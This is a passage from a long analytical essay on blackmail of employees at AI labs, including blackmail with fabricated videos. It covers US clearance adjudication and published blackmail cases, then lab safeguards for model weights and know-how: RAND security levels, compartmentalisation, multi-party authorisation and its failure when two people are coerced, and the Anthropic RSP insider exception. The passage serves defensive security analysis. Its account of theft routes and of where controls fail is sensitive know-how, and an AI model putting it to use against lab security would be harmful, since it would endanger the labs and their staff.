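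Like the fake in the engineer's case, the video mixed true and false details, and at least some viewers could recognise the man and the city. His employer still believed him, which kept the professional damage small but couldn't undo the humiliation. Because the case involves publication rather than a recruitment attempt, it is better evidence of what an employer can do after a release than of how people respond to a threat.

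### From money to access

Demanding access instead of money both helps and hurts the blackmailer. An engineer who copies a lab's files risks prison and harms colleagues she may like, so she should be more reluctant than Sam, who lost S$2,000 but betrayed nobody. But if the demand is for a small favour, she loses nothing that day by agreeing. Almost any employee can look up a name or describe a meeting, while someone who doesn't have $50,000 can't pay it however frightened they are.

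Most of the campaigns also depended on contacting many people. The senders spent almost nothing on each target and could ignore anyone who didn't reply. A state that wants one engineer's access could study her for months and talk to her for as long as necessary, as the blackmailers did with Joel. It would also avoid the mistake that exposed the November campaign, because no other recipient would have the same picture to compare.

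John had read online that blackmailers who only want money usually don't publish anything. A state may have its own reasons to release a fake, such as discrediting the target. Someone apparently thought the Moscow video was worth publishing even though the diplomat would then be useless as a secret source.

The low payment rates are therefore reassuring about crude emails to many employees, especially at a lab that responds as quickly as Singapore's government did, but they are weak evidence about a blackmailer who patiently targets one employee. An engineer who has given in to a demand for access has committed a breach she needs to hide, so she is even less likely than Sam to be counted in any figures.

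## How do security clearances treat blackmail risk?

A security clearance is a government's formal permission to see classified information. American clearance rules treat a secret as a blackmail risk mainly while the person hides it. Someone who has already told the people a blackmailer could tell has removed most of the threat and has a better chance of keeping a clearance. The rules fit the hypothetical engineer less well because she has nothing to confess, but a duty to report threats would still help her.

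### From a concern to a decision

The current rules are in Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent (2017). They took effect in June 2017 and were still in force in July 2026, when Hogan (2026) decided *ISCR Case No. 24-01190* under them.

Adjudication, the formal judgement on whether a person may hold a clearance, starts with a concern under one of 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as debts, drugs and foreign ties. The adjudicator checks whether the facts match the guideline's disqualifying conditions, then looks for mitigating conditions, which count in the person's favour. Finally, the adjudicator judges the whole person, considering how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, their motive, how likely they are to repeat it, and how easily someone could use it to pressure them.

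Adjudicators can refuse a clearance over a single condition that raises a security concern. They must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant. They can also grant a clearance with a warning, or with measures to manage a specific risk.

Blackmail comes up mostly under three of the guidelines.

| Guideline | What raises a concern | What counts in the person's favour |
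|---|---|---|
| B, foreign influence | Contacts or conduct that a foreign interest could exploit; signs that foreigners are trying to make the person more vulnerable | Casual contacts; deep ties to the United States; prompt reporting of foreign contacts, requests and threats |
| D, sexual behaviour | Behaviour that leaves the person open to coercion | The behaviour no longer gives anyone a basis for coercion; it was private, consensual and discreet |
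| E, personal conduct | Conduct, or hiding one's conduct, that leaves the person open to exploitation or duress | Positive steps to reduce the vulnerability; the information is unsubstantiated or comes from a doubtful source |

Under Guideline E, hiding something can be a problem even when the thing itself is legal. A blackmailer has little leverage over an employee whose wife already knows about his affair. If he hides the affair from her, he may lose his clearance, and he normally will lose it if he refuses to answer an investigator truthfully.

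### Three men who paid

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals rules on disputed clearances for defence contractors' staff and publishes its decisions without the applicants' names. Several of these applicants had paid blackmailers.

*ISCR Case No. 24-01359* (Foreman, 2025) granted a clearance to a 26-year-old analyst who had been blackmailed. In September 2023 he exposed himself on a video call with a woman he had just met on a dating site. She recorded the call and demanded $5,000 but settled for $3,000, the last $1,000 of which he borrowed from a friend. When she asked for another $5,000 in October, he refused and told his parents, the police, his supervisor and several friends. He didn't tell his security officer, but he admitted the incident when an investigator interviewed him for a top-secret clearance.

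Foreman found that the analyst had shown poor judgement and made himself vulnerable to coercion, which raised concerns under Guidelines D and E. But the incident had happened once, almost two years earlier, and he no longer used dating sites. His family, friends, girlfriend and employer all knew about the video, so nobody could use it to coerce him any more.

In *ISCR Case No. 23-02154*, Borgstrom (2024) refused a clearance to a 68-year-old network engineer who had paid a blackmailer between $3,000 and $4,000. In 2017 the engineer, who was married, wired $200 to arrange a meeting with a woman from an adult website. A man then called him, threatened to tell his wife, and later sent him pictures of dead bodies. The engineer stopped paying only when the bank that handled the transfers suspended his account, and he admitted that he might otherwise have continued.

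He had worked for a defence contractor throughout and told nobody there. When an investigator asked him about the transfers in April 2023, he promised to inform his employer, but he still hadn't done so at his hearing 17 months later. His wife didn't even know about the hearing. He was certain she would leave him if she found out, and he did not intend to tell her even if the blackmailer came back. Borgstrom accepted that the man was an excellent worker and unlikely to repeat the behaviour, but the original threat would still have worked on him, even though he said he had told his managers and security officer after the hearing.

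It therefore matters whom a person tells. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 16-03763* (2018), the Appeal Board reversed a decision in favour of a man who had not told the partner he lived with about his sexual activity with other women.

Telling people doesn't always save a clearance, though. Dorsey (2022), in *ISCR Case No. 20-03120*, denied a clearance to a 30-year-old whom a stranger, apparently in the Philippines, had recorded on a sexual video call in January 2019. He paid $1,000 over two days, then refused to pay more. By the end of February he had told his company's security officer, which the other two men had avoided doing. His family and roommate also knew. The company filed an incident report and took no action against him.

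He seems to have lost largely because Dorsey had no evidence that he had stopped making such calls to strangers. He had chosen a decision on paper instead of a hearing, and he did not reply to the government's file. Dorsey also held it against him that someone abroad had got him to act against his own interests. The stranger had wanted money, not secrets, but Dorsey still found this "far too close to a scenario that Guideline B seeks to avoid".

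Disclosure thus removes the threat of exposure, but it doesn't show whether the person would give in to pressure again. The same problem arises when the material is fake. If the engineer does the blackmailer a favour on Monday and reports the video on Wednesday, proving that the video is fake won't show that she can withstand pressure.

### The duty to report a threat

Directive 3 (Security Executive Agent, 2017) also requires clearance holders to report certain events in their own lives. These include any attempt to use blackmail or coercion to obtain classified information or other information that the law specifically protects from disclosure. Holders who fail to report can lose their clearance.

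A report should cover when and how the approach happened, who made it, any electronic address they used, what information they wanted, and the current state of the matter. The list doesn't include a copy of the compromising material, which should make reporting less humiliating, although an investigator may well ask to see the material.

Read literally, the duty wouldn't cover the message in the engineer's case, because the sender hasn't yet asked for information, or the demands for money in the three decisions. Other instructions are broader. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA (2021), tells companies with cleared staff to report anyone's efforts to compromise a cleared employee. DCSA's *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat* also lists concern about being the target of attempted exploitation among the things to self-report. This wording suits blackmail much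 better, since the first demand is often for money or something harmless.

### The exclusion of gay employees

The American government once treated gay people as a group as vulnerable to blackmail, with very little evidence. In 1950, the Senate committee that heard the doubtful story of Alfred Redl concluded that gay people were unfit for government work, partly because a blackmailer could threaten to expose them. In 1953, President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for treating someone as a security risk. Thousands of federal employees lost their jobs over the following years.

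One of them was Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service dismissed in 1957 and who spent decades campaigning against the policy. Critics pointed out that the policy was circular. Officials feared exposure largely because it meant dismissal, so the government was creating much of the threat it claimed to fear. An official who reported a blackmail attempt to a security officer would have lost the job just as surely as one whom the blackmailer exposed.

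No evidence ever turned up to support the policy of excluding gay people as a group. A 1991 study for PERSEREC by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin looked at 117 Americans who had spied since 1945. Six were gay, and none of the six had acted because of blackmail. The study doesn't show that gay officials were never vulnerable, because the policy had kept many gay people out of sensitive jobs. Vassall's case in Britain shows that blackmail could work when exposure meant prison.

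The civil service dropped its general ban on gay employees in 1975, but clearance investigators kept treating gay applicants with extra suspicion. In 1995, President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 prohibited discrimination by sexual orientation in clearance decisions and ruled out any adverse inference from orientation alone. Later guidelines, including the text reproduced in the National Security Law Firm's *§ 147.6 Guidance D*, repeated this rule, and Directive 4 keeps it. Hiding a relationship can still raise a concern under Guideline E, whether the employee is gay or straight.

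The move from automatic exclusion to individual judgement has continued in other areas. The FBI now considers the context of some applicants' past encounters with prostitutes, which used to disqualify them automatically, according to Scripps News' *FBI to consider some applicants with history of prostitution under new hiring policy* (2026).

The history matters for fakes because an employer's own rules can again provide the threat, as automatic suspension would at a lab.

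### When there is nothing to disclose

Suppose the engineer held a clearance and reported the video the next morning. Guideline D requires sexual behaviour, and Guideline E requires conduct or the concealment of conduct. Neither requirement is met, because the video is fabricated and the engineer reported it. Guideline E also counts it in a person's favour if the information is unsubstantiated or comes from a source of questionable reliability, such as an anonymous blackmailer.

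Guideline B could apply even though she has done nothing wrong, because it covers signs that foreigners are trying to make a person easier to exploit. Promptly reporting a foreign threat would count in her favour. She may not know whether the sender is foreign, but the people she reports the message to may be able to find out.

If she keeps quiet, she could break the reporting rules, or lie to an investigator who asks whether anyone has threatened her. An adjudicator could hold either against her, because she would really have done it, even though the video is fake.

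The rules on proof are less reassuring, because when an applicant disputes a fact, the government only has to establish it with "substantial evidence", which according to Foreman can be less than a preponderance. In principle, a video could be sufficient evidence even if it is more likely to be false than true. The applicant would then have to rebut it or prove a mitigating condition. In one case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, an applicant's denials were enough because nothing contradicted them, but a convincing video would contradict the engineer's denials. None of these decisions involved a fake, so it is uncertain how a judge would treat one.

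Telling her husband also helps less than it would if the affair were real. The network engineer in Borgstrom's case could have ended the threat by confessing to his wife, however painful the consequences. This engineer's husband may not believe her, and the sender could always make another video. If adjudicators refused clearances to everyone vulnerable to that threat, hardly anyone with a photograph online could hold one, so they can reasonably judge only how she responded.

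Vetting doesn't help predict who will receive a fake. An investigator can find debts, an affair or relatives in Russia, but not a fake video that hasn't been made yet. Continuous vetting, which has largely replaced the government's periodic reinvestigations and keeps checking for new signs of risk, doesn't solve this. It produces about 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council also cites an estimate that continuous vetting identifies problems in high-risk positions three years earlier on average.

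At that rate, a lab with 1,000 employees could expect about 45 alerts a year. Some might reveal a real secret before a blackmailer found it. But fabricated material would produce an alert only after the target did something that left a trace, such as going into debt to pay the blackmailer.

### Will people report?

Clearance holders have reasons not to comply with their reporting duty. Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs, thinks some give in to criminals because they fear for their careers. He warns that people can lose their clearance by admitting the underlying conduct. His office handled a couple of blackmail or extortion concerns a year, and he found that most security briefings barely mentioned the subject.

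Bigley thinks clearance holders with a real secret may be seen as a security risk however they respond to blackmail. But he sees little security significance in an extortion attempt that the holder rejects. Someone who refuses to give in to a fake has no underlying conduct to explain, so her case should be closer to the rejected attempt than to the real secret. ClearanceJobs' *How AI Images, Doxxing and Deepfakes Could Impact Your Clearance* (2024) advises telling the security office right away about a threat to release fake nude pictures.

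The three decisions might discourage her. Only one of the men went to his security officer promptly, and he lost his clearance after waiting about three and a half years from his report to the final decision. But such cases are a poor guide to what usually happens after a report, because they reach a judge only when the government has already raised objections. Reports that raise no objections don't lead to published decisions. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often people who report blackmail lose their clearances.

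Fear of losing a clearance can keep people from reporting blackmail, even if the fear is exaggerated. The government could at least publish how many people report blackmail and what happens to them, which might show that the fear is exaggerated. Many troops similarly believed that getting mental health care would cost them their clearances, but *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows* (Winkie, 2023) reports that this seldom happens and calls the belief a "pervasive myth".

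Some people also fail to report blackmail out of ignorance, which is easier to fix than fear. The network engineer was embarrassed, but he also said he hadn't known until his 2023 interview that he was supposed to report the blackmail. The analyst was new to the job and didn't know how the authorities handled such incidents.

Directive 4 gives clearance holders some encouragement to report problems. The adjudicator should consider whether the person reported the problem voluntarily, answered truthfully and sought help. But the adjudicator should also consider whether to suspend the clearance until the case is settled. A person deciding whether to report can't know what the adjudicator will decide, and if her job depends on access, a suspension might end her career even if the final decision is in her favor.

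### Vetting in Britain

Britain's vetting rests on much the same reasoning. Under its policy, susceptibility to pressure, for example because of past or current conduct, is a reason to refuse a clearance. Developed Vetting, the most thorough of the standard levels, includes a long interview about the applicant's finances, relationships and private life. The interviewer is supposed to look for secrets and dishonesty, not to enforce a moral code. Holders have to report changes in their circumstances between reviews.

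Britain also long barred gay people from its most sensitive posts, and Vassall's conviction helped to justify that rule. John Major's government dropped the automatic bar in 1991, four years before Clinton's order. Britain has no public collection of vetting decisions like the American one, so it is hard to tell how its officials treat people who report being blackmailed. A British vetting interview about someone's private life is also no better than an American investigation at predicting whether someone will fabricate material about them.

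### What a private lab can copy

A lab can't get security clearances for its staff just because they have access to valuable model weights. According to RAND, a clearance requires a government sponsor and a job that needs access to classified information. Some lab employees qualify because they work on government contracts. A lab that tried to imitate clearance vetting on its own would soon run into legal restrictions.

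Labs largely can't use lie detectors. Some American agencies screen applicants with them, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from doing so. The Act allows a test in a specific investigation, such as one into a theft, if the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect the employee. Screening with polygraphs would be of little use to labs anyway. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 people that included ten spies, and found that a polygraph set to catch eight of them would also wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people.

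Discrimination law rules out anything like Guideline B as a general hiring policy. Federal law forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the ban on sex discrimination covers sexual orientation. Immigration law also protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from being rejected because of their citizenship status. The law makes exceptions for jobs with national security requirements under a statute or executive order, but a lab can't create such a requirement by deciding that its work is important. Export controls can limit which foreign staff may see certain technology, but they don't screen for vulnerability to blackmail.

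Asking about relatives abroad might harm a lab even where it is lawful. Many AI researchers were born outside the country they work in, so a rule that counted foreign relatives against employees would cast suspicion on much of the staff. It would also give an employee whose parents had been visited by the police a strong reason not to mention it. The exclusion of gay officials discouraged disclosure in the same way. A lab is better off asking employees whether they would want help if someone threatened their family.

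Privacy law limits how far a lab can look into people's lives. An American employer needs an applicant's written permission to buy a background check, and must notify the applicant before rejecting them because of it. Disability law restricts medical questions, including the psychological evaluations that clearance holders may have to undergo. In California, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, the constitutional right to privacy applies to private companies as well as the state, and employers generally can't demand access to personal social media accounts. Labs with staff in Britain or the European Union also have to justify collecting sensitive data such as details of someone's sex life.

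These limits weaken a lab's protection against fakes relatively little, because the methods they restrict are mostly for finding real secrets. But they make it harder for the lab to identify employees with hidden affairs or large debts, which traditional blackmailers can still use.

The parts of the clearance system that deal with threats are easier to copy, and a lab can copy them without asking whether an employee has ever had an affair. It can require staff to report any attempt to coerce them in connection with their work, using DCSA's broader wording instead of Directive 3's so that a demand for money or an unspecified favour counts. It can treat an early report as evidence of reliability. If an anonymous video arrives, the lab can treat it as unsubstantiated until someone has checked it.

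A lab should be more careful about copying the rule that any doubt counts against the employee. The government can defend the rule by arguing that nobody has a right to a clearance, but when the material is fabricated, the rule would let a blackmailer damage someone's career just by creating doubt. A lab can limit an employee's access while it investigates, without treating her as guilty or cutting her pay.

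It would also need something like a hearing. The three men who paid blackmailers could all read the case against them, answer it, and have an administrative judge explain the decision in writing. Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. An engineer at a private lab may therefore have fewer protections against a false accusation than a clearance holder, and she has to weigh that before reporting the video.

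## How well are model weights and know-how protected?

Labs can't predict through vetting who will receive a fake, so their security depends largely on what employees can do once someone has frightened them. Going by public information, labs protect model weights much better than know-how. They can make it slow and difficult for one person to copy a huge file, whatever that person's reasons, but they can do far less to stop someone from sharing know-how in a conversation. Much of the security they have disclosed is also designed to stop employees who want to steal, and helps less with employees who are afraid.

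### Extortion among 38 routes to the weights

For its 2024 report on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior staff from frontier labs and government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups that range from hacking to armed break-ins. Extortion is in the human-intelligence group, with bribing employees, placing a trained agent among job applicants, gaining financial or legal leverage over the company, and getting its leaders to grant access. RAND warns that a lab can't make up for weak defences against these methods by spending more on defence against hackers.

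RAND also sorts attackers into five levels of capacity. The lowest is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the highest is a state that puts 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation over several years. The middle level covers criminal groups of about ten professionals, as well as insiders, who have much less money but already have access to sensitive systems.

Attackers at both ends of this scale, from minor criminals to states, can use extortion. The experts disagreed far more about human intelligence than about hacking, but they agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND's description of extortion doesn't mention fabricated images or records, which would let even a weak attacker create leverage without meeting the target.

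### What each security level requires

The security levels SL1 to SL5 are RAND's estimate of what it takes to stop each of the five kinds of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures concerning insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training, access logs, and access only to what a job requires |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Regular training and a record of every sensitive action, but no attempt to stop malicious insiders |
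| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background checks, an insider-risk programme, multi-party authorisation, and training in how to recognise an approach |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | A stricter insider-risk programme, occasional integrity tests, and a waiting period before changes to the code that guards the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No unsupervised access for anyone, and personal protection for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material |

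Multi-party authorisation means that two or more people must approve a sensitive action. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and copying a full set of weights also requires approval from a senior executive, such as the head of security.

SL3 also limits how many people can access the weights. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on them through a channel with restricted output, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some of the experts wanted far fewer people, in the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unrealistic. Smaller limits protect better against blackmail because fewer employees could hand over the weights if threatened.

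SL5 is the only level at which RAND lists a measure specifically intended to make staff harder to threaten or extort. The measure consists of guards, counterintelligence support and similar help. This is surprisingly late, because RAND generally placed each measure at the lowest level where attackers could use the corresponding route, and it believes that even minor criminals can extort people. The expense of bodyguards for hundreds of engineers may explain the choice, but a lab could inexpensively offer a phone number for threatened staff to call at night. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected labs to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

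One piece of RAND's advice for SL3 could make things worse for a coerced employee. RAND suggests that labs warn staff that any tampering with sensitive files, even through negligence, will be aggressively prosecuted. This may deter someone thinking about selling a model, but it would also give an engineer who has already done a blackmailer one small favour another reason to keep quiet.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

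In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights and found 44 routes. Six are specific to know-how. Five of these work because an idea is small enough for someone to see, hear or remember: watching a building from outside, hiding microphones or cameras inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, and learning them from former employees. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. The report also lists seduction as a separate route, which the 2024 report did not.

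The difference in size greatly affects how well limits on outgoing data work. Under one arrangement RAND proposes for SL3, each approved researcher could take 1 gigabyte of results a month out of the system that holds the weights. At that rate, a single researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a 1-terabyte model. RAND advises labs to leave a wide margin by assuming that the weights are effectively at most a tenth of their actual size. Even then, one coerced researcher would need about eight years, by which time the model would be long out of date.

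The same limit barely protects know-how. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, takes up about 2 megabytes, so a month's allowance would cover 500 copies. An employee can also pass on an idea that fits into a few sentences without using the lab's network.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, so each employee learns only part of what the lab knows. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the five kinds of attacker. At ISL2, managers informally share sensitive research only with people who need it. ISL3 adds formal lists of who may enter each compartment. At ISL4, every compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who gets into one can't read the others. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments generally work in only one.

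Compartmentalizing information protects it whether an employee is greedy, careless or terrified, because nobody can reveal what they never learned. But it also seriously hinders research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether the extra security was worth this loss. Those who stressed the need for security mostly accepted that the loss was large, so the dispute was about how valuable a particular lab's secrets are.

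The higher levels also affect employees' private lives. At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights would have to disclose every relationship that could expose them to coercion. They would need approval for foreign travel, and a security team would look for unusual patterns in their movements and communications. At ISL5, some might have to live on or next to the lab's premises.

Travel rules could make it harder to stage a real incident, as the KGB did with Vassall, but they don't stop anyone from making a fake video from photographs on the internet. A rule requiring staff to disclose relationships could even give the blackmailer more leverage. The engineer would have declared no affair with the man from the conferences, since there was none, so the video would seem to show that she had both had an affair and broken a company rule by hiding it. A lab with such a rule would have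 to be especially careful to treat an anonymous video as unproven.

### What the labs say and what others report

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers the safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent theft of the model's weights. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic said that two people had to authorise access to weights and that it controlled which software could run on staff computers. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary.

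Press reports give some idea of how the labs watch and protect their staff. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation published that November. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff.

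Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. According to Constantin, the company wrote in the same filing that applicants with false identities had already targeted it, but described pressure on employees only as a possibility. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic has considered this risk but is no evidence that anyone has threatened its staff.

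OpenAI said in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights, and that its research systems could send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. Most other details come from the press. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former head of the National Security Agency. But if prosecutors are right about the recorder in the conference room, an employee recorded meetings there without being invited to them.

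Google has said for years that a second engineer must review code before it runs on its main systems, partly to limit the damage one insider can do. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, recommends protection in line with RAND's security levels, with higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. When prosecutors charged Linwei Ding in 2024, Google said it had strict safeguards against theft of trade secrets, but Ding had started uploading files about a year and a half before the company noticed.

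The team that works on Meta's most advanced models has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, Constantin writes, citing the *Financial Times*. Meta's February 2025 safety framework said that only a small number of experts would have access to a model with critical risks, and that security measures would be in place to prevent theft as far as was technically and commercially practical. Meta still needs to protect its unreleased models and know-how from theft, even though it has published the weights of other models.

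xAI stated in its risk management framework of August 2025 that its security was good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. It made no such claim about states. In July 2025, *Business Insider* reported that xAI had told the workers who help to train its chatbot Grok to install software that records which websites and applications they use. The company presented this as a way to manage their work, and it is unclear whether it monitors its engineers in the same way.

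Outsiders can't tell how many people at any of the five labs can read a full set of weights, how often approvers refuse requests, or how much training employees get about entrapment and blackmail. Some of this secrecy is sensible. RAND recommends at SL4 that labs keep the details of their weight security confidential, so labs may have protections they haven't disclosed. But a lab could explain, without helping an attacker, how it treats employees who report a threat, and none of the measures described above covers this.

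Hiring former intelligence officers probably helps, because they know how recruiters and blackmailers work. But it may also make employees afraid to report blackmail if they can only report it to the team that looks for disloyal staff.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, was meant to make the company highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights. The standard never covered all insiders, and Anthropic widened this exception in May 2025.

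Until then, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's summary of changes to the policy. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The policy used "sophisticated" for employees who had access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer could count as sophisticated because of her job.

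Anthropic called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly lowered its requirements about a week before it had to meet them. He also pointed out that outsiders couldn't know how many employees the exception covered. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a broader accusation that Anthropic quietly weakened the policy over time. The company did publish a note about the change, so "quietly" is debatable, but few people read the footnotes of such policies.

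The exception is significant for blackmail because a thief has most reason to threaten employees with access to the weights, and the standard no longer included protection against them. It also excluded anyone compromised by a state, such as an engineer whom a foreign service had blackmailed with a fake. The standard still covered mainly employees without such access who act for themselves, for criminals or for a competitor. Other critics have asked about the staff of cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. The policy appears to treat them as suppliers rather than insiders, although a blackmailer could threaten them too.

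Two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data also apply to employees with access, and may well stop many of them. The exception in the standard means that Anthropic didn't promise these controls would be enough. Anthropic has since reorganised the whole policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the entire industry should do, and introduces public goals for security and other areas, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The 2025 wording therefore shows what Anthropic was prepared to promise at the time, and may not describe its protection today.

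### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it have to state which kinds of attackers their security should withstand, and these must include insiders. They also agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights, and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats.

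OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these provisions, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can show in another way that its security is adequate.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they prevent people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. Companies can choose their own methods, but they must follow what they publish and risk a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

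The two sets of rules also differ on when a theft must be reported. Under the European code, a company should report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. In California, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A lab there might therefore never have to tell the state that someone had coerced an employee into copying a model.

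Both laws treat employees mainly as a possible source of danger. Neither the European code's provisions on insiders nor SB 53 appears to require a lab to help a threatened employee. SB 53 does protect certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but a private message about a fake video would not clearly qualify. A company could meet its legal duties in full and still have no plan for helping an engineer who receives such a message.

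### Honest, vetted and frightened

A simple test of these measures is whether each one still works when the insider is honest, vetted and frightened, like the engineer in the invented case. She passed her background check, likes her colleagues and has no wish to harm the lab, but she is now considering doing what a stranger tells her.

Even regular vetting is too slow to stop this kind of blackmail. If a lab screened employees with access to weights every six months, as RAND proposes, a blackmailed employee's next check would be three months away on average, but the blackmailer wants an answer within a week. Labs still need vetting to find impostors, such as the applicants Anthropic warned its investors about.

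Security training can help, depending on its content. Many courses teach people to be suspicious of flattering strangers, generous job offers and unexpected romance. An employee who has learned only this may blame her own carelessness when someone threatens her with fabricated material. If the course also explains that anyone with a public photograph can become a target, and tells her whom to call, she has a reason to report the threat before she has done anything wrong.

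Monitoring detects behaviour, so an employee who tries to copy an unusual amount of data should set off an alarm whether she is greedy or scared. But if she looks up one name or describes one meeting, the records may show nothing odd. Colleagues can't be counted on to notice either. A US Defense Department study cited by RAND found that people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. In the other cases apparently nobody had, although those employees had often had far longer than a few days to give themselves away.

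Good records can also clear an innocent person, an advantage the labs rarely mention. RAND recommends logs that nobody can edit, starting at SL2, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest marking each person's copy of sensitive data so that a lab can trace a leak. If someone sends the lab a forged record that shows the engineer passing on a document, investigators could check whether she ever opened it and whether the copy carries her mark. These checks wouldn't always be conclusive, but they would be much better evidence than her word alone. Forged proof of a leak could then be less frightening to employees, if they know such checks exist.

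Limits on outgoing data protect model weights even if an engineer gives in to blackmail, because she can't speed up the connection. They may also protect her. If it is widely known that no employee can remove a model alone, a blackmailer has less reason to demand one, and she can truthfully say that she can't deliver it. The blackmailer may not believe her, or may ask for know-how instead.

Separate offices help in a similar way, because an engineer without a pass to the building where a team discusses its next model can't report on those discussions. But they don't stop people who have a pass from repeating what they hear inside.

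### When a gang coerces two people

Multi-party authorisation is the measure that should help most against a single coerced employee. A robbery in Belfast shows why it is useful and how it can fail.

On the evening of Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of two officials at the Northern Bank's cash centre. They held one man's family at home and took the other man's wife away. They ordered both men to go to work as usual on Monday and to help the gang that evening, after the other staff had left. The gang drove off with £26.5 million, and the hostages survived. Police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement.

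The gang apparently needed both men, and it coerced both. A two-person rule works only if at least one person is free to refuse. If someone threatens both, each may approve the other's actions, and the records will show that they followed procedure. Neither vetting nor loyalty would have helped much, because the men had good reason to put their families first.

Still, having to control two people made the crime much harder. The gang had to take over two households, hold the hostages for about a day, and trust that neither man would raise the alarm at work. Many criminals couldn't have managed it. The rule might well have protected the money from someone who could coerce only one official. It would also have taken some pressure off that official, who couldn't have opened the vault alone.

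A blackmailer who has fabricated material about one engineer can do the same to a second for very little money, without sending armed men to anyone's home. But a blackmailer working from far away can't stop the two engineers from calling for help, and each new target is another person who might report the threat.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people at a lab can approve copies of the weights, as at SL3, and that each has a 5% chance of giving in to blackmail, independently of the others. If the lab requires one approval and the blackmailer threatens one person, the chance of success is 5%. If the lab requires two approvals and the blackmailer threatens two people, the chance falls to 0.25%. If the blackmailer threatens all 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives in and a 26% chance that at least two do. But if each of the 20 has a 10% chance of reporting the threat,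 there is an 88% chance that the lab hears from at least one of them.

Those figures assume that the second person knows what is going on. Often the frightened employee will ask a colleague for a routine approval, and the colleague may grant it without looking closely. Multi-party authorisation then fails even though only one person has been blackmailed. It works only if approvers have the time to check a request and the standing to refuse it, even when it comes from someone senior.

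At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that guards the weights take effect, giving more people time to see and block them. A delay is particularly useful against coercion. In Belfast, every extra hour would have increased the gang's risk of discovery. During a day's wait, the engineer's panic may fade, a colleague may ask her what is wrong, or she may change her mind and tell someone.

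Police later charged one of the two officials with taking part in the robbery. He denied it, and a judge acquitted him in 2008 after the prosecution dropped its case. An employee who acts under threat leaves much the same evidence as an accomplice, so a lab that investigates a coerced engineer will also have difficulty telling the two apart. The investigation would be easier if the engineer could report the threat before complying.

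The bank made many of the stolen notes useless by withdrawing its banknotes and issuing new ones in different colours. A lab can't do anything similar about stolen weights, and a two-person rule doesn't cover what an engineer says about her work in conversation.

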